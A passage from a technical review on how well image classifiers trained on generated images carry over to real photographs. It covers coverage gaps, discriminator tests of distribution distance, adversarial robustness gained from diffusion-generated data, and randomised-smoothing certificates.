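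The guarantee depends on knowing R, and counting images by condition can underestimate R. Suppose all of generator A's night images show moonlight, but a quarter of the real night photographs have none. The ratio for "night" is still 4, but for moonless night it is infinite, and the generator misses 5% of the real distribution. Dividing the images more finely could reveal further gaps. According to Odunlami and colleagues, it is hardly possible to verify full coverage in realistic settings.

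### Partial coverage

Let m be the share of the real distribution that the generator doesn't cover, and let R be the ceiling on the ratio elsewhere. The classifier could be wrong about every uncovered input, so

err_P(h) ≤ R · err_Q(h) + m.

If the generator in the first example (R = 5, 1% errors) misses 3% of the real distribution, the ceiling rises from 5% to 8%. For generator B, the highest finite ratio is 1.5, the error rate on generated images is 1.6%, and 20% of the photographs were taken at night, so the ceiling is 1.5 × 1.6% + 20% = 22.4%.

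The same inequality is useful when the generator can produce every real input but produces some extremely rarely. A developer can choose any R and let m be the share of real inputs whose ratio of real to generated probability exceeds R. Raising R reduces m but multiplies the error on generated data by a larger factor.

Further training on generated data can reduce the first term but not m. Odunlami and colleagues prove this with a classifier that follows the best possible rule wherever the generator produces data and the opposite rule elsewhere. If the class of networks is flexible enough to approximate this classifier, some network in it is nearly optimal on generated data and nearly as wrong as possible on the uncovered part. No generated example falls where this network is wrong, so even an unlimited supply would not reveal the errors.

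Ordinary training can also fail on real data that the generated data don't cover. In another simulation, the real and generated points began in identical disks, and the researchers gradually moved the generated disk away. When they moved it across the boundary between the two classes, one class disappeared from the training data, and the error on real points rose almost in a single step to the level of random guessing. At a shift of 0.225, the best runs were still as accurate as possible while the worst did no better than guessing, although all used the same training procedure. When the researchers moved the disk along the boundary, both classes stayed in the training data, and the median error remained well below the guessing level even after the disks had separated completely. The harm from a gap in coverage therefore depends on where the gap lies relative to the labels, and a developer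 usually can't determine that without real data.

### No coverage

Two distributions can be very close in Wasserstein distance without sharing a single input. For example, among the numbers 0.000, 0.001, 0.002, ..., 0.999, the real inputs could be the 500 whose last digit is even, and the generated inputs the 500 whose last digit is odd. The same rule labels both, giving 1 to numbers with an even last digit and 0 to numbers with an odd one. Shifting every generated number down by 0.001 turns the generated distribution into the real one, so the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.001. Yet a classifier that always answers 0 has an error rate of 0% on generated data and 100% on real data.

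Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use a similar example to show that a shared labelling rule doesn't make transfer safe. For the threshold classifiers described above, half the HΔH-divergence is only 0.002. The other penalty in the bound from the previous section, λ, is 0.998, but computing it requires labelled real data.

They then prove that no learning method can avoid this problem. Suppose two labelling rules agree on every generated input and give opposite labels to every real input. A learner given labelled generated data and unlabelled real inputs receives the same data under both rules, so it returns the same classifier. That classifier's real error rates under the two rules sum to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The theorem holds for any number of examples. A similar argument shows that a common labelling rule and a small λ are not enough when the input distributions are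 far apart.

Covering the real distribution with only a tiny share of the generated data barely helps. Suppose 0.1% of the generator's output is even numbers, all correctly labeled. The generated data now cover the whole real distribution, with a density ratio of 1,000. A classifier that always answers 0 is wrong on 0.1% of the generated data but still wrong on all the real data, which the bound allows.

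One way around the impossibility result is to let the learner decline to return a classifier. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) gives an algorithm that takes labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, and either rejects them or returns a classifier with a guarantee on its test error. The algorithm must usually accept if the two input distributions are identical, but it may reject if they differ. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks. Its guarantee is relative to a benchmark that includes λ, so an accepted classifier may still have a high error rate if no single network fits both distributions.

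Some image generators leave gaps like those in the number example because of how they are built. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that a network can't fill a space with more dimensions than its input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If a GAN computes it from 512 random numbers, its possible outputs have zero volume in the space of all such images, just as a curve has no area. Real images probably lie on a thin surface too, and two such surfaces almost never match exactly over any region. Some discriminator can then separate real images from generated ones perfectly, however close the surfaces are. To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou froze a GAN at three stages of training and trained a new discriminator against each version. Each discriminator's error quickly fell to zero, even when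 the GAN's images had become very good.

This argument leaves the question open for newer generators. Odunlami and colleagues note that diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps, may give positive probability density to the entire space. Their images could then formally cover the real ones, but with a density ratio too large for the bound to be useful.

### Lipschitz conditions restore a guarantee

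The number example is consistent with the Wasserstein bound for Lipschitz losses. The classifier's loss is 0 on every odd number and 1 on every even one, so it changes by 1 over a distance of 0.001. Its Lipschitz constant L is 1,000 and the distance W₁ is 0.001, so their product is 1 and the bound allows a real loss of 100%. A small Wasserstein distance limits the error only if the loss can't change much over that distance.

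The loss can change abruptly when either the true labels or the classifier's answers do. In the number example, the classifier always gives the same answer, but the true label flips at every step. In Odunlami and colleagues' construction, the true labels may change smoothly while the classifier switches between the right and the wrong answer. Their guarantee therefore limits how steeply both the labels and the classifier's answers can change.

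Let f be the classifier's log-odds for the label 1, meaning the logarithm of that label's probability divided by the other's, and let f* be the true log-odds. The classifier's answer depends only on whether f is above or below zero. Suppose f changes by at most L_f per unit of distance, and f* by at most L*. Around a generated input x on which the classifier gives the best possible answer, neither sign can change within a radius of

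r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L_f , |f*(x)| / L* ).

If the classifier's log-odds at an input x are 3 (a probability of about 95%) and L_f is 2, its answer can't change within a distance of 1.5 from x. If the true log-odds at x are 2 and L* is 4, the best possible answer can't change within 0.5. The classifier therefore gives the best possible answer for every real input in a ball of radius 0.5 around x. If we draw a ball calculated this way around every correctly classified input that the generator can produce, the classifier's error on real inputs exceeds the best possible error by at most the share of real inputs outside all the balls. For example, if 92% of photographs fall inside a ball, the excess error is at most 8 percentage points, even if the generator never produces an exact copy of any of them.

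A developer can enforce L_f by limiting the network's weights but can't control L*, which is a property of the world. Generated labels show how steeply the true probabilities change between generated inputs, not between a generated input and a real one. Knowledge of the task may justify assuming, for example, that small changes in pixels rarely turn a sparrow into a finch. But real photographs may differ from generated ones by much more than that, and then balls small enough for the assumption to hold would contain few real inputs.

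### The discriminator test

Real and generated inputs have no overlap, apart from sets of probability zero, if and only if some discriminator can separate them perfectly. A developer can't try every discriminator, but can train one and test it on held-out images. Its balanced accuracy a is the average of its accuracies on real and generated images.

The lower limit of 2a − 1 on the total variation distance, used in the previous section, follows from these two accuracies. If A is the set of images that the discriminator classifies as real, they are P(A) and 1 − Q(A), so

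2a − 1 = P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

If a discriminator tells real images from generated ones with a balanced accuracy of 99%, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.98, which makes the total variation bound useless. The accuracies on real and generated images need to be computed separately and then averaged, because overall accuracy depends on how many of each there are. On 10,400 real images and 1,000 generated ones, a discriminator that classifies everything as real is right 91% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, which implies nothing about the distance.

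The test images are only a sample, but *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) shows how to turn a classifier's scores on samples into a lower limit on the distance that holds with high probability. A simple version uses Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 real and 1,000 generated test images and 99% accuracy on both, the distance is at least 0.89 with 95% confidence.

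A successful discriminator also gives a lower limit on the density ratio R, which must be at least P(A)/Q(A). If the discriminator is 99% accurate on both real and generated images, R is at least 0.99/0.01 = 99, so a classifier with a 1% error rate on generated data could be wrong about 99% of real data. The test can't distinguish a generator that never makes certain real images from one that makes them very rarely.

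A discriminator's failure to tell generated data from real data doesn't show that the two distributions match. As *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) explains, 2a − 1, where a is the discriminator's accuracy, equals the distance only for the best possible discriminator. If the best possible accuracy is 95% but a developer's discriminator reaches only 80%, the developer estimates a distance of 0.60 when it is 0.90. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove a more general limit in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. A discriminator with p parameters can gain an advantage of at most ε in distinguishing a distribution from a fixed collection of roughly p/ε² samples from it, ignoring constants and logarithms. A generator that only repeated those samples could therefore pass the test while missing almost everything else in the distribution.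 Showing the discriminator more images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

The result depends heavily on the discriminator. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares twelve versions of detectors, which are discriminators meant to work on images from many generators. Their accuracy on images from the generator Flux ranged from 47% to 98%. In one comparison in *AIGI-26* (2026), all six detectors had accuracies between 46% and 60% on images from FLUX.2, a newer version of Flux. A developer who used only one of the weaker detectors might conclude that the images were almost indistinguishable from photographs. Coverage tests should use a discriminator trained on the generator being tested. Such a discriminator has a much easier task than one that must recognise images from unfamiliar generators.

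A classifier can also separate real from generated images by differences unrelated to what the images show. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined a collection in which the real images were compressed JPEG files and the generated ones were uncompressed. A detector trained on part of this collection recognised 80% of other real photographs as real when they were uncompressed, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. It had evidently learned to treat compression as a sign of a real image. Image size had a similar effect. In one of the collections used in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), the compression settings in the file header were enough to separate real from generated images, without any pixel data.

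Such differences count towards the total variation distance, but they don't show that the generator has missed a species or a lighting condition. A developer can remove some of them by processing all the images alike. *TextFake* (2026), for example, strips the metadata and re-saves every image as a JPEG at 99% quality. Traces of earlier, stronger compression can survive this, so putting the generated images through the same resizing and compression as the real ones is safer.

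The discriminator's scores can also help locate gaps. If D(x) is the probability that the best possible discriminator assigns to x being real, given equal numbers of real and generated examples, the density ratio at x is D(x) / (1 − D(x)). For generator A's night images, D is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8, which gives the correct ratio of 4. With actual images, a discriminator given every pixel will often score all photographs near 1, which does little to show where the gaps are. A discriminator given only a few features, such as brightness and the bird's pose, may be more informative about those features, but it can't detect gaps in anything else.

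### Four image generators and an adversarial classifier

Odunlami and colleagues tested four image generators by having them produce images meant to match real photographs in content. The photographs came from eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears, with 1,300 photographs in each class. A language model that accepts images captioned every photograph, and the captions served as prompts for the generators. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated all 10,400 photographs, and the more expensive HunyuanImage 3.0 recreated 1,000, for a total of 32,200 generated images.

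The near-perfect separation reported in the previous section came from a discriminator based on V-JEPA, a vision network whose training data don't include ImageNet. The researchers measured its accuracy within each class, comparing images of the same animals with matching descriptions, so it couldn't have succeeded merely because a generator produced too many images of one animal. But ImageNet photographs are mostly compressed JPEGs of varying sizes, so differences in file processing may explain part of the result unless all the images were processed the same way.

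They also built the adversarial classifier that their theory predicts, by training a network on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted ones. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on generated images and reached 99.25% on real ones. A network can do this only if it can tell the two kinds of image apart, at least implicitly. If the generated images covered the real ones well, a large enough set of them would include images similar to the real ones but with the opposite labels, and no network could fit both. The experiment is therefore further evidence that the two kinds of image barely overlap. It also shows that a buyer who tests a supplied classifier only on generated images could accept one that is wrong about nearly every real image.

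### How ordinary classifiers behave

The researchers say that normal training would almost certainly never produce a network like the adversarial classifier. The 90 architectures mentioned in the previous section show what ordinary training produces. The researchers trained each one from scratch on correctly labelled generated images, covering 14 families that included convolutional networks and transformers. The nearly linear relation between error rates on generated and real images was strongest for Qwen-Image, with a squared correlation (r²) of 0.92.

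This correlation is good evidence that error on generated images can separate strong architectures from weak ones on this task, but that error is less useful for choosing between two that are nearly equal. With an r² of 0.92, the scatter around the line is 28% as large as the overall spread in real error, so if real error rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions from the line are typically off by about 3 points. The correlation also does not show how large the real error is. If every network's real error rate were 10 points plus twice its error rate on generated images, r² would be 1, but a network with a 2% error rate on generated images would have a 14% error rate on photographs.

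*LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) compares accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on four shifted versions of it, and finds that networks trained only on images follow a different line from networks trained on images and text. The 90 architectures all learned from scratch on generated images, so their line may not apply to a pretrained network such as CLIP.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise, combined with many irrelevant features, can also break the correlation between accuracy on two distributions or even make it negative. A network may use those features to fit the noisy labels, which lowers its accuracy more on the shifted data than on the original data. Generators often produce mislabelled images, so a developer should check the labels before relying on such a correlation.

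A good result on one real dataset also may not carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested language models on several shifted versions of the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. After accounting for performance on the original data, it found no clear relationship between success on one shifted test set and success on another. So even if classifiers' errors on generated images predict their errors on ImageNet, they may not predict their errors on photographs from field cameras.

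Comparisons between models on generated data can be reliable even when the absolute scores are not. *SciCoQA* (2026) tests how well language models find discrepancies between scientific papers and their code, using both real discrepancies and model-inserted ones. The share of real discrepancies each model found had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of inserted ones it found. The paper still recommends using the generated cases only to compare models and the real cases to measure how well they perform.

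## Carrying adversarial robustness over from generated images

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Studies on CIFAR-10 mostly limit its size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Adversarial training alters each training image within the chosen limit, typically in ten small steps that raise the classifier's loss, and then trains the classifier to label the altered image correctly.

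Training for adversarial robustness benefits greatly from additional images, and generators can supply millions of them. The resulting classifier may resist attacks on generated images, but in use it will face attacks on real ones.

### A bound on average robustness

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, measure robustness as a distance. For an image x with label y, let r(x, y) be the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier h does not label y, which is 0 if h gets x wrong. The average robustness of h under P, Rob_P(h), is the expected value of r(X, Y) for a fresh example (X, Y) from P, and Rob_Q(h) is the same average under Q.

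Their theorem uses the conditional Wasserstein distance, D. This is the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated images of one class, averaged over the classes in proportion to their frequency. If each class has the same frequency under Q as under P, then for any classifier

| Rob_P(h) − Rob_Q(h) | ≤ D.

If D is 0.02 and the nearest misclassified input is, on average, 0.60 away from a generated image, then the average distance for real images is at least 0.58.

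The proof moves each generated image to a real partner:

1. Within each class, pair the generated images with real ones so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Over all classes, that average is D.
2. Take a generated image u and its real partner x, which share the label y. One way to reach a misclassified input from u is to go to x first and then to the misclassified input nearest to x. So r(u, y) is at most the distance from u to x plus r(x, y), which means that r(x, y) is smaller than r(u, y) by at most the distance between the partners.
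3. Averaging over all pairs shows that robustness falls by at most D in the move from generated to real images. Exchanging the roles of u and x gives the same limit in the other direction.

The Wasserstein bound on error needed a loss that changes gradually as the image changes, but classification error changes abruptly. The distance from an image to the nearest mistake always changes gradually, because moving the image by some amount changes that distance by at most the same amount. The theorem therefore needs no assumption about how smooth the classifier is.

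D depends on the labels because each generated image is paired with a real image that has the same label. If a generator labels some finches "sparrow", those images must be paired with real sparrows, which increases D. In the example with odd and even last digits, every generated number had the label 0 and every real one had the label 1, so none could be paired and the theorem did not apply. But computing D requires labelled real images, as estimating λ did.

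D covers only the change of distribution, so the estimate of Rob_Q(h) should still come from held-out generated images.

Sehwag and colleagues prove that no better bound holds for every classifier and every pair of distributions. If a generator moves each real image part of the way towards its nearest misclassified input, the difference in robustness is exactly D. They leave open whether some training method guarantees a smaller loss of robustness. Adding real images to the generated ones barely tightens the bound. When a share p of the mixture is real, D is multiplied by 1 − p, so adding 50,000 real images to 10 million generated ones reduces it by about half a percent.

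To check the theorem, they built an artificial problem with ten classes, each a normal distribution in 128 dimensions. A Wasserstein distance between normal distributions can be calculated exactly from a formula, but no such formula exists for photographs. As they changed the means and covariances, the difference in robustness stayed below the bound.

### From average robustness to robust accuracy

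Two classifiers with the same average distance to the nearest mistake can have very different accuracy under attacks of a given size. If the nearest mistake is 1 unit away from every image, no attack of size 0.5 succeeds. If it is 2 units away from half the images and the classifier already gets the other half wrong, the average is also 1, but robust accuracy at size 0.5 is 50%.

Sehwag and colleagues do not state a version of their theorem for a fixed attack size, but an elementary one follows from the same pairing. Let acc_Q(ε) be the share of generated images that h labels correctly after every possible change of size up to ε, and acc_P(ε) the same share for real images. For any δ between 0 and ε,

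acc_P(ε − δ) ≥ acc_Q(ε) − D/δ.

The average distance between partners is D, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction D/δ of the pairs are more than δ apart. In every other pair, changing the real image by up to ε − δ leaves it within ε of the generated image. If h labels the generated image correctly under every change up to ε, it therefore also labels the changed real image correctly.

Suppose robust accuracy on generated images is 70% at ε = 0.5, and D is 0.02. Choosing δ = 0.25 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 0.02/0.25 = 8 points, so at least 62% of real images are still classified correctly under every change of size up to 0.25. Choosing δ = 0.10 extends the guarantee to changes of up to 0.40, but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 20 points, to 50%. Setting δ equal to ε guarantees an accuracy of at least 70 − 4 = 66% on unaltered real images.

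These figures depend on a D far smaller than developers can expect. The bound is vacuous unless D is less than ε. Under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the largest colour-value difference between a photograph and its generated partner would have to average less than 8 steps out of 255, so the generator would need to produce near-copies of almost every photograph the classifier will be given.

Sehwag and colleagues measured the average pixel distance from a generated image to the nearest real one and found values between 9.0 and 10.1 for seven generators. If these are Euclidean distances with colour values from 0 to 1, using 9 for D and 0.25 for δ would give a loss of 3,600 points. These measurements probably overstate D because any sample of photographs is sparse, so even two samples of real photographs from the same distribution would lie far apart. A developer therefore can't establish a useful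 value of D by measuring distances between images, though the measurements don't prove that D is large.

### Ranking generators with a robust discriminator

An ordinary discriminator is little help in choosing a generator either, because it can recognise almost any generated image from faint traces. Sehwag and colleagues make its task harder. Their robust discriminator must tell real images from generated ones even after an adversary has changed each image by up to ε. As ε grows, the adversary can make the two kinds of image look more alike, and the discriminator's accuracy falls towards 50%. It falls sooner if the two distributions are close. Their measure, ARC, is the area between this curve and the 50% line:

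ARC = ∫₀^∞ (best robust accuracy at ε − ½) dε.

They prove that D is at least 4 × ARC. An adversary who knows how real and generated images are paired can move both partners to their midpoint whenever they are at most 2ε apart, and no discriminator can then tell them apart. The best accuracy at ε therefore exceeds ½ by at most half the share of pairs more than 2ε apart. Summing that excess over all ε gives ARC, which is therefore at most D/4. If the best discriminator is perfect up to ε = 0.01 and no better than chance beyond it, ARC is 0.005 and D is at least 0.02.

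To test the measure, the researchers took a million images from each of seven generators trained on CIFAR-10, one a diffusion model (DDPM) and the other six GANs. They adversarially trained the same small network, ResNet-18, on each set alone and attacked it on real test images. The table compares the results with the accuracy of an ordinary discriminator, FID and ARC. FID (Fréchet inception distance) is a standard image-quality score that compares the features a pretrained network extracts from real and generated images. Lower FID and ARC values are better.

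| Generator | Robust accuracy on real images | Ordinary discriminator | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 98.3% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 99.9% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 99.9% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 99.9% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 99.6% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 99.9% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 99.9% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

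The ordinary discriminator scores almost every generator near 100%. A much weaker one, with two convolutional layers, singles out DDPM at 59% but ranks WGAN-ALP last instead of third. FID ranks StyleGAN ahead of DDPM and puts DiffBigGAN, the least useful generator, fourth. Computing FID with features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 does not correct the ranking. ARC ranks all seven generators correctly.

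The test covered only seven generators and one dataset, and differences in labelling may explain part of the result. DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN produce images without labels, so the researchers labelled them with a classifier that is 99% accurate on real test images. The other four, which include the three weakest generators, produce an image for a requested class, and that class serves as the label. ARC also predicts ordinary accuracy less well than robustness. It ranks StyleGAN above WGAN-ALP and E2GAN, but without adversarial training, images from those two gave more accurate classifiers than images from StyleGAN.

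ARC gives a lower limit on D, so a large ARC proves that real and generated images are far apart. The bound on real robustness needs an upper limit on D, which a small ARC doesn't provide. Suppose a generator makes perfect images of cats and dogs but swaps their labels. No discriminator can tell these images from photographs, so ARC is 0, even though D is the distance between cats and dogs. Poor training can lower the ARC estimate further, as it can with ordinary discriminators.

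The robust discriminator can also score individual images. The researchers sorted 6 million DDPM images into ten groups by how easily the discriminator recognised them as generated, then trained a classifier on each group plus the real training images. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the groups. Keeping the best-scoring 10 million of 15 million images gave an average gain of only 0.5 points over a random choice under the ℓ∞ limit.

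### Measured gains on real images

Robust accuracy measured on real test images estimates robust accuracy on P directly, so it needs no bound on D. Researchers usually measure it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

When Sehwag and colleagues added 10 million DDPM images to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, robust accuracy on real test images rose from 53.1% to 60.6% under the ℓ∞ limit. One earlier method had reached 59.5% with extra real photographs, but others using such photographs had already done better than 60.6%. Under the ℓ₂ limit, a smaller network improved from 67.7% to 74.4%. The gain depended on the generator, as the same number of StyleGAN images lowered robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit to 52.5%. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, 400,000 DDPM images added only 0.3 points.

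Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far more and better generated images could raise these scores. They made seven sets of images with FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65, mostly by varying the number of steps that one diffusion model took to produce an image. They then adversarially trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million images from each set. One of the formulas they fitted to the results predicts the loss on attacked test images as

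loss = A/N^α + B/M^β + E,

where N is the number of weights in the network and M the number of training images. A, α and β are constants, while B and E depend on the FID of the images. The formula also predicted the loss for two sets left out of the fit. FID was more useful here than in the comparison of seven generators, probably because most of these sets came from the same diffusion model.

Adding generated images helps less when their quality is poor. With the worst set, the most efficient way to use ten times as much computation was to make the network about 5 times larger and the dataset about 2 times larger. With better images (FID 1.76), the increases were about 3.6 times for the network and 2.7 times for the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used these results to choose network and dataset sizes, and raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to 73.71% with a network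 trained on one real image for every seven generated ones. Another network, trained only on generated images, had a robust accuracy of 71.7% on real test images, so robustness learned entirely from generated images can carry over to real ones.

Their formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Matching their estimate of human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time.

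Part of the ceiling comes from invalid images in the test. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or turned it into something else. The test still uses the original labels, so it marks a classifier wrong for naming what an altered image now shows. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

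The three people would have scored 90.46% on the whole test set, close to the predicted ceiling, if they had correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right. The agreement is only weak evidence that the formulas give the true limit, because it depends on that assumption and because the attacks were aimed at the network, not at the people.

### The best current results

On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson and colleagues still led in April 2026. All top ten entries depend on generated images, either directly or through a network trained on them. The highest entry that lists no generated images has a robust accuracy of 66.56%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the leading entry trained on 50 million generated images and has a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

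These scores need careful comparison because some fall under stronger attacks. MeanSparse modifies the leading network by suppressing small variations inside it. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it as the most robust model. But under an attack adapted to the modification, its score falls to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. Another entry drops from 71.28% to 64.20% under a stronger attack.

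The best current result appears to be 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which Wu, Song and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They trained a vision transformer, an architecture that needs a lot of data, on a mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and diffusion-generated images. In a shorter experiment with a smaller transformer and a weaker attack, robust accuracy was 56.9% after training on the real photographs alone and 73.6% after training on generated images alone. The generated images help even though the diffusion model learned from the same small set of photographs.

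It is unsettled why generated images help so much. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that image quality is the most important factor. They found that networks trained with generated images concentrate the information they use for classification in fewer dimensions, possibly because generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues' results still show that quality matters over a wide range of FIDs, but they don't rule out that another factor matters more.

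Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features. With 50 million generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. On ImageNet, 4 million generated images alone raised the robust accuracy of two pretrained networks by 4.9 and 3.3 points under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. These gains are far larger than the 0.3-point gain of 2021, although the networks, image sizes and attack limits all differ.

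Robust classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found the robust ones 7.6 points less accurate on average. Generated images can reduce this loss of accuracy. In the experiment with 10 million DDPM images, accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 84.9% to 87.0%, and robust accuracy also rose.

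All these scores come from test photographs of the same kind as those the generators were trained on, and they may not hold for other photographs. They also do not extend to other kinds of attack. One of the leading CIFAR-10 networks, trained against ℓ∞ attacks with 50 million generated images, has a robust accuracy of 69.78% under the ℓ₂ limit of 0.5, while Wu and colleagues reached 86.06% by training for that limit. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with larger, visible changes. Networks they trained on images partly covered by coloured geometric patterns were robust to patterns of new shapes but not to patterns in new colours.

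## Certifying individual inputs after training on generated data

A per-input certificate guarantees that no attack up to a given size will change the classifier's prediction on that input, whereas robust accuracy only measures performance against attacks that somebody has tried. The certificate can hold for a real photograph even if the classifier learned only from generated images.

### Randomised smoothing step by step

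Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when we add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value of the image. To certify a photograph x, their procedure takes four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x with f and take the most common label, say "finch", as the candidate.
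2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many f labels "finch".
3. Turn the count into a lower limit, p, on the probability that f labels a noisy copy "finch". The limit holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is ½ or less, abstain. Otherwise return "finch" with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a share p of the distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. Suppose σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, which requires about 90,300 "finch" answers out of 100,000. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The smoothed classifier then answers "finch" for every image whose Euclidean distance from x is less than 0.64, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. For comparison, a change of length 1.0 could alter 100 pixels by 25 steps out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

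To see why this works, suppose an attacker shifts the photograph by some change of length d. The noisy copies now scatter around the shifted photograph, but the two clouds of copies overlap, so the share of "finch" answers can fall only so fast. Cohen and colleagues find the base classifier for which it falls fastest. This classifier answers "finch" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and something else on the other side. Its share of "finch" answers after the shift is

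Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a shift of 0.40 lowers the "finch" share to 68%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Any other base classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share, so "finch" keeps its majority up to that distance. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone isn't enough to guarantee a larger radius.

The number of noisy copies limits the radius. Even if f labels all 100,000 copies "finch", p is only 0.99993, so the radius is 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. More noise permits larger radii but makes the bird harder to recognize. On ImageNet, the best noise level for radius 0.5 was σ = 0.25, where the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 49%. For radius 3, the best level was σ = 1.0, where it was right on 44% of unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 12%. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110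 seconds.

### Why the training data do not appear in the proof

Unlike the transfer bounds, the smoothing proof doesn't involve P or Q. Its only random sample is the noise, which the developer draws from an exactly known distribution. The theorem assumes nothing about x or f, so it holds whether f was trained on generated images, trained on wrong labels, or not trained at all.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g, so a developer who certifies g and then deploys f on its own loses the guarantee. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false because of unlucky noise, so on average up to ten in 10,000 could be false. An attacker can also alter a photograph so that the vote is nearly tied. The exact g would still give the right answer, but a deployed version that estimates the vote from a sample would often abstain.

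Training data affect how many photographs earn a certificate and how many certified labels are right. Noisy images barely overlap with clean ones, so a base classifier trained only on clean images may do badly on noisy copies, which keeps p low. Cohen and colleagues therefore add the same noise to the training images.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

A classifier that labels every input "finch" gives the same label to every noisy copy of a photograph. With σ = 0.5, its certified radius is 1.9 around every photograph, including those of sparrows, which it mislabels. The certificates are valid because no attack within that radius changes the label.

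Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the label is also correct. It is an average over a test set, so it again depends on the distribution the images come from. Suppose the conservation group trains a smoothed classifier on generated images and requires a radius of at least 0.5 on 1,000 test images of each kind. The figures below are invented.

| | Generated images | Field photographs |
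|---|---|---|
| Certified and right | 820 | 560 |
| Certified and wrong | 10 | 140 |
| Not certified | 170 | 300 |

Certified accuracy is 82% on generated images and 56% on photographs, although every certificate is sound in both cases. Certified labels are wrong 1.2% of the time on generated images and 20% of the time on photographs. Anyone who tests only on generated images and treats a certificate as a sign that the label is correct will therefore trust too many wrong labels on photographs.

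The group can learn part of the second column without any labels. Certification needs only the photograph, so the group could run it on unlabelled photographs and find that 70% earn a certificate. Certified accuracy on photographs can't exceed that, apart from sampling error. The group would need real labels to find out how many of the certified predictions are correct.

Smoothing also removes the jump at the decision boundary that stood in the way of the Wasserstein bound on error. The probability that f mislabels a noisy copy of an image changes gradually as the image changes, by at most 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of distance. This follows from a later result that Cohen and colleagues cite. If D is again the conditional Wasserstein distance, and each class is equally common in both distributions, the error rate of f on noisy photographs exceeds its error rate on noisy generated images by at most

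D / (σ√(2π)).

For σ = 0.5 and D = 0.02, the bound is 1.6 percentage points. It requires no assumptions about the classifier, but it does require a small D, which developers can't establish for photographs. In practice, they measure certified accuracy on real test images.

### Gains on real test images

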